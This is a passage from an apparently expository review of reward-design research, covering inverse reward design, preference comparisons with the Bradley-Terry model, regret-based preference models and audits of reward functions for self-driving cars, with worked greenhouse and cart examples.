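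In a second version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed on the design maps. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A draft that relied on the second sensor would send the robot into the lava. But a draft that relied on the first would have worked just as well on the design maps, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

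The hardest version had no label for lava, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. The method still worked well when the draft was a formula over the raw measurements. It did much worse when the draft depended on a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target, since the classifier could label lava as a target before the inference began.

No person wrote a reward function for these tests. The researchers drew the draft reward functions at random in the simpler versions and set the values themselves in the harder one. The Lavaland results therefore show what a system can gain if designers behave as the model assumes, but they don't show whether designers behave that way.

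### A separate reward for each environment

A designer with several yards usually has to find one function that works in all of them, and a change that fixes the cart's route in one yard can spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate function for each environment. Each function is then a separate piece of evidence about the same true weights, so the program multiplies the likelihoods:

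P(w | all drafts) ∝ P(w) × P(draft₁ | w, M₁) × P(draft₂ | w, M₂) × …

They tested this on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Thirty people set the weights for a robot crossing five grid worlds, and 60 others did the same for a robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. All participants used sliders and designed rewards both separately and jointly. The researchers needed a true reward to measure against, so they showed participants the route it produced and asked them to reproduce that route.

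Averaged over the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time than joint design, participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease, and its regret in new environments was 69.8% lower. Some of the drop in regret could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting up the task, so Ratner and colleagues applied the same inference to the jointly designed functions. Separate design still had significantly lower regret.

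In the grid-world study, all participants did the separate condition first. Practice should have helped them in the joint condition that followed, especially because the five environments were the same, although boredom could have made them do worse. The arm study varied the order and found the same advantages, so the order is unlikely to explain them.

In further grid-world experiments, separate design did better when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. The advantage disappeared when each contained only two, because the trade-offs were easy with either method, and when each contained all five, because people had to set every weight for every environment. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, separate design no longer saved a significant amount of time, though its regret stayed lower.

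Participants were shown the right route, so they didn't have to decide which behaviour they wanted, which is the part of the job that domain experts find hardest to delegate. The studies therefore measure how well people turn a known behaviour into numbers, but not whether they know which behaviour they want. A grower who designs for five yards that have no seedbed will learn nothing about seedbeds from either method.

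### Choosing the environment most likely to expose a mistake

Designers also revise their draft reward functions after watching them fail. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns this process into a series of questions. The program picks the most informative comparison between possible reward functions, and the designer makes it. This did substantially better in new environments than plain inverse reward design. The designer can also compare reward functions that produce poor behaviour, so the program learns which of two bad results the designer minds less.

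In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had the program choose the environment instead. It keeps a set of plausible true weights, estimates how much a new draft for each candidate environment would narrow that set, and shows the designer the most informative environment. For the grower's cart, another yard with only paths and grass would do little to narrow the set, but a yard with a seedbed could settle the open question.

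He and Dragan tried this with a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road, past two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six terms, including speed, steering effort and distance from other vehicles. Fourteen robotics experts from their institution took part. They were practitioners rather than driving specialists, and they designed for the driving style they preferred.

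After ten minutes with the six terms, the experts designed and revised rewards over four rounds under each of three methods. The program picked the next road scene for its information, for its difficulty (how close the other cars and cones were) or at random. Nobody knew the true reward, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven criteria in new scenes:

- driving too fast
- driving too slowly
- accelerating or steering harshly
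- hitting a car
- hitting an obstacle
- leaving the road
- driving in the wrong lane

Rewards designed with the informative scenes led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also judged that their current draft rewards produced worse behavior in these scenes than in the ones picked for difficulty. Some of the informative scenes looked easy, including one where the car crashed on a nearly empty road.

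The count misses some bad driving. Tailgating breaks none of the seven rules, and several scenes the experts rated as failures had no violations because the car narrowly avoided a collision. The count can also penalise a reward that does what its designer intended, since an expert who prefers brisk driving may accept harsher acceleration than the researchers allowed.

The program can only propose scenes that its simulator can produce. If the simulator has only two cars and two cones, the program will never show the designer a pedestrian. The program also can't suggest a missing term, but if a scene makes the designer realise that one is missing, the designer can add it and the program will reinterpret the earlier drafts.

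### When the model of the designer is wrong

All of these methods assume that a draft works reasonably well where its author expected to use it. Some drafts fail even there, as the grower's heater bonus did. Inverse reward design would treat the temperature swings the bonus caused as evidence of what the grower wanted. Its β parameter can allow for random errors, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors to later work. Designers can reduce this risk by watching the behaviour before they hand over the function, and checks against an expert's ranking of behaviours can also catch such drafts.

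Marklund and colleagues prove that reward-value confusion can do the same damage when a system learns from a person's choices. In their stepping-stone example, the outcome is just as bad when the person compares steps by the long-run value of the states they lead to and the learning algorithm interprets those choices as information about reward, even if the person never makes a mistake.

Z(w) also depends on an assumption about which drafts the designer could have written. Suppose that the grower's first yard had been the one with the seedbed, and that the setup screen had a field for grass but none for seedbeds. Every draft the grower could write would send the cart across the bed, so the draft would be no evidence about whether seedbeds matter. But if the program assumes that the grower could have penalised seedbeds, it lowers the chance that they matter from 50% to 11%.

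Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, call this a misspecified choice set. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

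The experiments measured the harm from the wrong assumption using simulated people who gave demonstrations in grid worlds. Median regret was zero, so the assumption typically did no harm. Results were worst when the person lacked the best option and the robot's list of options left out some that the person had. The person's choice could then be the worst one on the robot's list, and the robot learned the opposite of the truth. Average regret was 2.06 in these cases, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list contained all the person's options plus some the person lacked.

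Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers of such systems err on the side of a long list. This should prevent the worst reversals, but it wouldn't have helped with the peanuts or the setup screen, where the list was already too long. In those cases it would be better to ask whether the shopper saw the other packet, or whether the grower had any way to mention seedbeds.

Newer methods rely on assumptions of the same kind. When the robot of Merker and colleagues asks someone to focus on certain features, it interprets the answer as if the person had ignored all the others. The simulated respondents did ignore them, but the robot will slightly misread a real person who also takes the stove into account. A formal model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that, given the true reward, the designer's draft is independent of the environment in which the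 system will act. That assumption would not hold for designers who tune their drafts by watching the system in that environment. Inverse reward design allows for such tuning, but only if the program is given the environment they were watching.

### A supervisor who confuses two buttons

Designers can also be wrong about the world. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe an agent that can press one of two buttons. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and either ends the task. The supervisor wants the agent to reach the safe state but has confused the buttons, so no reward function will both look right to them and produce the outcome they want. A reward function that favours the button they think is safe will lead to the unsafe state, and one that favours the other button will look wrong to them.

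Inverse reward design looks for a single true reward that explains the draft and also applies in the new environment. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that such a reward may not exist. Instead, the expectation that the agent ends up safe carries over from the supervisor's picture of the world to the real one.

Their proof relies on the example's task ending on arrival, which means the supervisor can only reward pressing a button. If the supervisor could reward being in the safe state, the same reward function would work whichever way the buttons were wired. Experts whose beliefs may be wrong should therefore state rewards for results, not for the actions they think will bring them about.

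That advice doesn't remove the problem, because false beliefs also cause omissions. If the grower thinks the cart can't climb the kerb around the seedbed, they have no reason to write a penalty for driving on the seedbed.

The wording of a question matters for the same reason. If the agent asks whether to press the left button, the confused supervisor will give the wrong answer, and asking them to compare the two buttons will only confirm that answer. If the agent asks "Do you want to end up in the safe state?", the supervisor will answer correctly despite the confusion. Asking "Where do you think the left button leads?" reveals the mistake, so that someone can correct it.

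Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm starts with the written reward and a model of what the person believes about the world, and computes the behaviours that would be best if those beliefs were true. Any state that none of these behaviours visits might be one the person wants to avoid, and any state that they all visit might be one the person wants to reach. The algorithm then searches for a policy that satisfies all of these possible wishes in the real world. If there isn't one, it asks the person "do I need to avoid s?" or "do I need to visit s?" about the states in conflict.

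On simulated grids with 121 squares and misplaced obstacles, this took about 12 questions on average. The algorithm never chose a policy that broke an expectation, whereas a baseline based on inverse reward design broke six on average. But the baseline was a simplified version that skipped the Bayesian inference and asked no questions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method. The answers came from a program with access to the truth, and the algorithm had a correct model of the person's false beliefs. A system that deals with real experts would have to find out both the truth and what the experts falsely believe.

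### Wishes that seem too obvious to mention

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the second requirement by assuming only a set of worlds that the person might believe in. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know that the city has a metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. They may want to see both, but they don't say so because they think every route passes them. A planner with the metro in its model could send them underground the whole way.

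The method looks for such bottlenecks, which are states that every successful route passes through in some world the person might believe in. If the real world allows a route through all of them, the system takes it without asking. Otherwise, it plans its questions so that it needs as few as possible. On most of the simulated 8 × 8 grids, it needed about three questions, compared with nearly 12 for a system that asked about every bottleneck.

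Tulli and colleagues assume that people can recognise a subgoal even if they wouldn't have listed it. This seems reasonable, since the students ticked objectives they had failed to write down, but no real users have tested the method. The method also can't recover a wish unless its fulfilment looks inevitable in one of the candidate worlds.

Requests in prose can rest on false beliefs too. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined real conversations between programmers and coding agents and judged about 47% of the instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the task. In one illustration, a user sees an error about a missing module and asks the agent to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it does not fix the error.

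The agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of the flawed cases. They mostly followed the instruction literally or just asked for clarification. Asking may sometimes have been the right response, so the figure probably understates how often the agents behaved sensibly.

Ruan and colleagues then built 390 scenarios in which a user's request rests on a mistaken belief. They compared asking a language model directly for a solution with asking it to work out the user's belief and background first. Working these out first improved most scores. GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the six models tested, gained 13 points on average. Language models wrote the scenarios and graded the answers, although human graders largely agreed with the grades.

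Every user in the scenarios is mistaken, so the scores can't measure how often a model would doubt a user who is right. For example, a grower who asks the cart to cross a seedbed may know that nothing has been sown there yet.

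## Comparisons in place of numbers, from 2017

Inverse reward design needs a draft reward function. A grower who can't write a usable one may still be able to watch two nights in the greenhouse and say which went better.

In 2017 two groups of researchers trained systems on people's comparisons. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), used pairwise comparisons in simulated driving because people struggle to demonstrate some behaviours, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and to say how much reward a behaviour deserves. Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. Developers later used comparisons to fine-tune large language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, and researchers have since looked more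 closely at what people are judging when they compare.

### From an answer to a weight

Most of these methods use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the returns of two trajectories under the respondent's true reward function, then

P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Two trajectories with equal reward each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one has a reward one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if the difference is three points, its chance is 95%. The size of the rewards therefore matters, since doubling every reward keeps the ranking the same but implies that the respondent makes fewer mistakes.

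The warm night burns eight units of fuel, while the thrifty night burns two and leaves the house cold for three hours. Each unit of fuel subtracts one point. The program starts with equal probabilities that a cold hour subtracts one point or three. The warm night scores −8. The thrifty night scores −5 if each cold hour subtracts one point and −11 if it subtracts three. The grower should therefore choose the warm night with a probability of 1/(1 + e³), about 5%, in the first case, and about 95% in the second. If the grower chooses it, Bayes' rule raises the probability that a cold hour subtracts three points from 50% to about 95%. The other possibility keeps the remaining 5%, so later answers can raise its probability again if this choice was a mistake. In the polyhedral method, a single mistake could permanently rule out the true weights.

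A neural network has too many weights for a program to list the candidates, so the program adjusts the weights in small steps that make the recorded answers more probable. Suppose it currently estimates a penalty of two points per cold hour. The two nights tie at −8, so the model gives the grower's answer a probability of 50%. The logarithm of that probability rises at a rate of (1 − 0.5) × 3 = 1.5 per point added to the penalty. A step of 0.1 times this slope raises the estimate to 2.15 and the probability to 61%.

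### Choosing the next pair

Sadigh and colleagues also had the program choose the pairs. It treated the possible weights as a region in space and looked for the pair whose answer would remove the most volume. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in this criterion. It favours pairs whose answer the program can't predict, and they proved that a pair of identical trajectories always gets the highest possible score. The method had worked in practice only because the search usually settled on some other pair.

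Even when the options differ, they may be too close for the user to tell apart. If a robot is learning how fast to move and assigns equal probability to every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, the criterion leads it to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

Bıyık and colleagues chose pairs by expected information instead:

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a question with two answers, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the chance of the first answer. The first H term is the program's uncertainty about what the respondent will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the respondent's weights, which is high when the respondent finds the options hard to separate. The best pairs are therefore those the respondent can easily choose between but whose answer the program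 can't easily predict.

Here are four pairs the program could show the grower before it has any answers. The volume score is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², with p averaged over the two possible costs of a cold hour.

| Pair | First option chosen if a cold hour costs 1 | First option chosen if it costs 3 | Volume score | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm night or thrifty night | 5% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.72 bits |
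| Two more units of fuel or one more cold hour | 27% | 73% | 0.50 | 0.16 bits |
| Two identical nights | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Warm night or the same night with four more units of fuel | 98% | 98% | 0.04 | 0 bits |

The volume score doesn't distinguish among the first three pairs. By expected information, the first pair is more than four times as useful as the second, and the third and fourth are useless.

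In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, learning was faster with the information criterion in all four tasks. They then recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order, and found those chosen by the information criterion easier. In the simulated tasks, participants also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. Before the comparisons, the researchers had asked everyone to rank the features, to make their answers more consistent. The ranking may have shaped the preferences that the questions then measured.

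The method can also be used to decide when to stop asking questions. The program should stop as soon as no remaining question is worth the respondent's time or other resources it would take. That calculation assumes a question is easy to answer when the returns differ greatly, but a large difference in return may still be hard to see in a video.

### What comparisons leave in place

Experts can compare options without assigning numbers to them. Comparisons can also prevent reward-value confusion if the options are complete trajectories that start from the same state. The grower who gave five points for heating a cold house would probably not pick the seesaw night over the steady one after seeing both, because the seesaw night has no benefits still to come after it ends.

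Omitted features are harder to deal with. A hand-written list may fail to represent what users want, so *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* presents a method that learns both the features and their weights from comparisons. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) instead adds questions about features to the comparisons. This method learned faster in simulation, and in a laboratory study of driving styles people preferred the resulting behaviour to behaviour learned from comparisons alone.

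Even a program that can learn new features needs pairs that show them. If the grower sees only nights with dry air, no choice between them can reveal that damp matters. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from robotics. An untrained robot mostly falls over, so the obvious early comparisons are between standing and lying on the ground. If people make only those comparisons, the robot learns to stand still. People also need to indicate that crawling forward is better than lying still, although neither looks much like walking.

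### Reward collected or distance from the best choice

Long trajectories take time to watch, so researchers often show people short fragments instead. This brings back a problem that complete nights had avoided, because the situation can be better or worse at the end of a fragment than at its start. The standard method ignores this difference and assumes that people compare partial returns, meaning the rewards collected within each fragment.

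Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret, or how far each fragment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If V* is the total reward that the best policy would go on to collect from a state, and chance plays no part, then

regret = V*(start) − (reward collected + V*(end))

For example, the models can give different results for two hours in the greenhouse. The reward is the original −|T − 20| − F, without discounting, and several hours of the night remain.

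| Fragment | Reward collected | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| A: the house is at 16 °C, the heater runs on high, and the temperature rises to 18 °C | −4 | 0 |
| B: the house is at 20 °C, the heater is off, and the temperature falls to 18 °C | −2 | 2 |

Fragment A collects less reward, but running on high was the best action. In fragment B, the controller saves one unit of fuel, loses two points for the cold, and then needs an extra unit of fuel in the next hour to warm the house again. The probability that the grower prefers A is 12% under the partial-return model and 88% under the regret model. Most growers would probably choose A, because the controller is repairing the situation in A and making it worse in B.

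Knox and colleagues tested the models on 50 Mechanical Turk workers who passed attention and comprehension checks. The workers first learned a delivery game in which a van loses money on every move, can pick up coins, earns $50 at its destination and loses $50 if it hits a sheep. They then gave 1,812 preferences between short stretches of driving. When the van had earned nearly the same reward in both stretches, people still tended to prefer the one that left it better placed.

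The regret model predicted the answers better overall, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each answer, so the typical probabilities were about 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model's advantage is real, but most of the variation in people's answers remains unexplained. The regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often with small samples of answers, though both models nearly always did well with large ones.

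Knox and colleagues point out that the regret model assumes people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less plausible where they have less expertise. Their participants also worked from a reward function the researchers taught them. A plant expert has their own goals and knows what healthy seedlings look like, but may not know the best way to run a heater overnight.

The models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. In another example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. Someone who compares outcomes without error will prefer winning to the safe result and the safe result to losing, whichever the prize, so even an unlimited number of these comparisons can't show whether to take the risk. If the person judges the decisions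 instead, their answers depend on the prize.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program treats their answers as judgments of reward. In the greenhouse, the program would learn to give fragment A zero points and fragment B minus two. Over a whole night, these scores add up to the negative of the night's regret, so the best night still scores highest. The mistake is much less harmful than the grower's five-point bonus because regret subtracts the value of the state that the system leaves.

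The misreading can still cause trouble in tasks that end early. Under the partial-return model, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't affect comparisons between fragments of equal length, so the program can't learn the right constant from the answers. This does no harm in the greenhouse, where every night has the same number of hours, but the grower's cart stops when it reaches its destination. If every correct move should score zero and the learned function is slightly too high, each move earns a small positive reward, and the cart gets the highest total by never arriving.

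### Changing the answers to fit the model

If people don't answer as the program assumes, researchers can change the program or try to change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change the answers in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. One practical reason to do so is that a program that assumes regret has to keep working out the best behaviour under its latest reward function, whereas one that assumes partial return only has to add up rewards.

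The participants learned a version of the delivery game and its reward function. The researchers then tried to steer them towards one of the models in three ways:

- displaying each path's partial return or regret next to it
- teaching people to calculate one of these quantities and to use it when choosing
- changing only the wording of the question

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to think of partial return, and which path reflected "better decision-making" to encourage them to think of regret.

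In one variant, tunnels moved the vehicle to random places. For this variant, the researchers also targeted a third model, in which people judge how much the vehicle's prospects improved, including through luck.

| Method | Target | People in each group | Answers moved towards the target | Better reward function learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39 and 42 | yes | yes |
| Display | Regret | 43 and 42 | yes | yes |
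| Training | Partial return | 10 | yes | no, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | yes | yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 | yes | yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 | no | yes |
| Wording | Partial return | 9 | yes, slightly | yes |
| Wording | Regret | 9 | not significantly | yes |
| Wording, with tunnels | Improved prospects | 10 | not significantly | yes |
| Wording, with tunnels | Regret | 10 | not significantly | mixed |

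The judgements in the last column are based on graphs of how often the learned reward functions led to near-optimal behaviour, not on a statistical test. Most groups had nine or ten people, so small effects would be easy to miss.

Training people to use regret didn't carry over to the new game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game exhausted the participants, who reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained in partial return. People's untrained answers were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement. Question wording had an unintended effect in the game with tunnels, where "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider improved prospects but moved their answers significantly towards regret.

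Whether these methods correct respondents or tell them what to say depends on what information they add. A clearer question can specify what to judge without suggesting the answer. For example, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" doesn't favour either path. Similarly, asking a grower whether to judge the last hour alone or the whole night leaves the choice to the grower. If growers then answer differently, they may have been answering another question before, much as the gamblers did when they chose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

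The researchers, however, calculated the display's figures from the reward function that the program was supposed to learn, so a participant could simply pick the better number. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore present the display as a proof of concept that nobody could use in practice. If a designer showed real experts figures from a draft reward function, the experts' answers would partly repeat the draft and make it look more accurate than it is.

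Training falls in between. It teaches a rule without revealing which path is better, but the rule covers only the considerations in the formula. If an analyst trains the grower to add up degrees and fuel, the grower may no longer object to a night with dripping windows. The experiment couldn't detect this kind of loss, because the reward function the participants had learned was complete by definition.

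Participants trained in partial return followed that rule more closely, yet the program learned a worse reward function from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to what partial returns can't reveal, such as the constant that determines whether the cart ever arrives. How closely people's answers match a model is therefore a poor measure of success. In a game, researchers can compare the learned reward function with the true one, but for an expert's own goals they would have to show the expert the resulting behaviour.

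Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking people to judge both outcomes and decisions, and keeping the two sets of answers separate. For example, people judge winning a lottery to be better than losing it, but they also judge buying the ticket to have been a mistake.

### Telling people which feature to watch

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that the respondent takes every feature into account. Merker and colleagues relaxed this assumption by giving each feature its own attention weight β:

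P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βᵢwᵢ(φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B))))

Here φᵢ is the amount of feature i in a trajectory, wᵢ is its reward weight, and the sum runs over all features. When the robot directs someone's attention to the neglected features, it sets β to zero for every other feature, which removes those features from the formula.

Suppose the program asks the greenhouse grower to consider only the cold hours. The warm night has three fewer of them, so the grower should choose it with 95% probability if each cold hour subtracts one point, and with more than 99.9% probability if each subtracts three. Choosing it now raises the probability of the three-point penalty from 50% to only 51%, whereas the same choice raised it to 95% when the grower also weighed the fuel. The instruction helps the program learn that cold is bad, but the program learns little about how much fuel is worth burning to avoid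 it.

The simulations by Merker and colleagues had the same weakness. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, directing attention to it helped at first, but the learned reward became less accurate as the questions continued, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. Resetting the robot's estimates for neglected features was more reliable, improving results over standard question selection by an average of 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten.

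The 12 people in the user study compared ways for a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. The researchers told them the four objectives, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop, and showed them three good trajectories, so they weren't teaching the robot their own preferences. The robot also received a correct list of the neglected features, which it would normally have to work out for itself. The gains therefore show how well people can convey a given goal under favourable conditions.

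Explanations made the questions easier to answer and reduced the perceived workload. But participants didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and one was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain, but haven't yet tested this with people.

They also compared the effort with that of an earlier group of 12, who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Comparing videos was far less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload scale), but overall workload wasn't significantly lower.

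### Comparing a single feature

The importance of a feature can change with the situation. A robot arm should keep its distance from a hot stove but can safely pass over a cold one. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, have people teach such changes separately from their general priorities. The person compares two situations and chooses the one in which the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the stove. If the stove is off in both, the person can call them equal, however close the robot is. The program uses the answers to build a "calibrated feature", a version of the distance that counts for less when the stove is cool. It can then reuse this feature when learning the priorities for another task.

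In tests with simulated respondents, once the method had learned the calibrated features, it needed a tenth as many comparisons of overall preference as rival methods to reach the same accuracy. With only five or ten of those comparisons, it was up to 15% more accurate than the rival methods. The simulated respondents answered from the kind of calibrated features that the method assumes, which probably favoured it.

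In the study with real people, twelve participants answered 100 questions about each of two features of a robot carrying a sharp or blunt utensil. They then rated the original feature and the versions that the program had learned from the first 25, the first 50 and all 100 answers. They preferred every learned version to the original and rated the one from 50 answers above the one from 25, but using all 100 brought no significant further improvement. No participant taught the robot with a rival method, so the tenfold saving was shown only with simulated respondents.

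The participants taught their own preferences, which varied. Only six of the 12 shared the same general view of how a utensil's sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, so a program that used the most common view would have been wrong for the other six.

The method still needs someone to supply the original features in a form people understand. In the simulations, random pairs also missed some important situations, so the program did not learn that distance from the stove hardly matters when the stove is off.

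### Comparing whole groups

Kompatscher and colleagues tried to get more information from each answer by letting people compare groups of behaviours. Their interface arranges up to about 200 short videos in a circular chart, with similar movements close together. The user selects two groups, removes any videos that don't belong, and says which group is closer to the goal. The program turns this answer into pairwise comparisons. For groups of five and three videos, it samples five pairs that together include every video at least once. An earlier method used all 15 possible pairs, but when they tried this, the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

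The largest reported gain comes from tests with simulated respondents. Across six tasks, robots trained with the interactive method earned 69.34% more reward than those trained with ordinary pairs, after rescaling to make the tasks comparable. The simulated respondents used the true returns to choose groups that spread their comparisons evenly from bad behaviour to good, which real users can do only by eye. The method also produced more pairs from the same number of answers. With all methods limited to the same number of pairs, its advantage over ordinary comparisons was no longer statistically significant.

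The human study involved ten people who used reinforcement learning in their daily work. They had 21 minutes with each interface to teach a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right, with height as a tiebreaker.

| Measure | Ordinary pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that contradicted the assigned goal | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

Participants produced 86.7% more pairs with the group interface, although each answer about a group counts as several pairs. The trained robot did better in seven of the ten cases, but the difference in average reward wasn't statistically significant. Participants rated the group interface more efficient and more useful but harder to use.

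Kompatscher and colleagues hope to save time for specialists such as physicians, who don't have time for hundreds of comparisons. Their ten participants had an easier task than a physician would, since anyone can see at a glance whether a robot is moving to the right. A physician comparing two groups of treatment histories would have to read every history to notice that a patient didn't belong.

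## Experiments on specialists who write reward functions, from 2021

Comparisons let people avoid writing numbers, but many reward functions still begin as a formula that a practitioner writes by hand. In the early 2020s, researchers began checking published formulas for mistakes and watching practitioners write new ones.

### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. Researchers in robotics and machine learning had written the reward functions. They knew how a system would use the reward values, but they weren't necessarily specialists in road safety. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the publications in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its task, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing information.

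They then applied eight checks:

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Shaping | The formula rewards a way of driving instead of a result |
| Order of preference | A trip that everyone would call worse gets the higher return |
| Risk | The formula permits more risk than people would |
| Loopholes | The trained car keeps doing something unwanted that earns reward |
| Missing considerations | No term covers an outcome that people care about |
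| Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the formula to improve the results of training |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the task, such as when a trip ends |

Failing any of the first four means that the formula has a fault. The last four are reasons to look more closely.

Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly used reward shaping, and another two arguably did. Their reward functions gave points for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight, which often, but not always, go with good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten publications studied in detail used shaping, and none of them separated it from the true goal or explained why it should be harmless. One, about a racing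 game, reported that its cars took worse lines around the track because they always tried to stay in the middle.

Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive and adjusted the formula until they liked the result. Knox and colleagues accept this in two situations, when a designer is tuning reward shaping that is kept separate from the goal, and when a designer revises the goal itself after learning more about what they want from watching the car's behaviour.

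### How many crashes a formula permits

To check the order of preference, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They assumed that everyone would choose the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return. Here are five of the nine:

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
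|---|---|---|---|
| Town streets | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town streets with a target speed | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crowd of pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Road junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

(The review's appendix prints −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but the formula gives about −2,342, which also fits the risk threshold that the review reports.)

In the first task, the car earned one point for every metre of progress and lost 0.00002 points for a collision that did the maximum damage. At the roundabout, a car travelling at 5 metres per second earned about five points every tenth of a second and lost ten for a collision, so a fifth of a second of driving offset the penalty. In the third task, a parked car lost points every second for being below the target speed.

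Some of these figures depend on guesses about the length of the route or the speed of the car. One of the seven functions also came from the racing game, where crashes don't injure anyone. But the gaps in the first three rows are so wide that better guesses would be unlikely to reverse the order.

The last two functions pass this test, but they could still permit a great deal of risk. To measure it, Knox and colleagues looked for the crash rate at which a formula ranks driving and staying parked equally. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. If a share p of trips succeeds, the expected return from driving is

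10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50

This equals 0, the return of the parked car, when p = 5/6. The formula therefore ranks driving above parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Five safe trips earn exactly what one crash loses. For any three returns, the threshold is

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

Knox and colleagues converted the threshold into a distance per crash to compare it with human driving. At p = 5/6, the car completes five trips for every crash and covers half of a sixth trip, so with trips of 10 km it drives 55 km per crash. In the crowd task, the threshold is 25 completed trips per crash, but each trip is about 40 metres long, so the formula permits a crash roughly every kilometre. At the junction, it permits one every 110 metres.

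For comparison, they estimated that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 travels roughly 2,000 km between crashes that the police record. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. In the example with 10 km trips, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 2,000 points instead of 50 to meet even this standard.

The comparison is rough because a metre through a crowd is more dangerous than an average metre of road, and the police don't record every bump. But even the most cautious of the nine formulas allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the drunk teenager has, which these two differences are unlikely to explain.

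A designer may also have a good reason to set a low penalty for crashing. An untrained car crashes constantly, and if the penalty is high, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer could start with a car that already drives fairly well, or start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value during training. The right temporary penalty depends on how well the car currently drives, so it is part of the training method and shouldn't be part of the goal.

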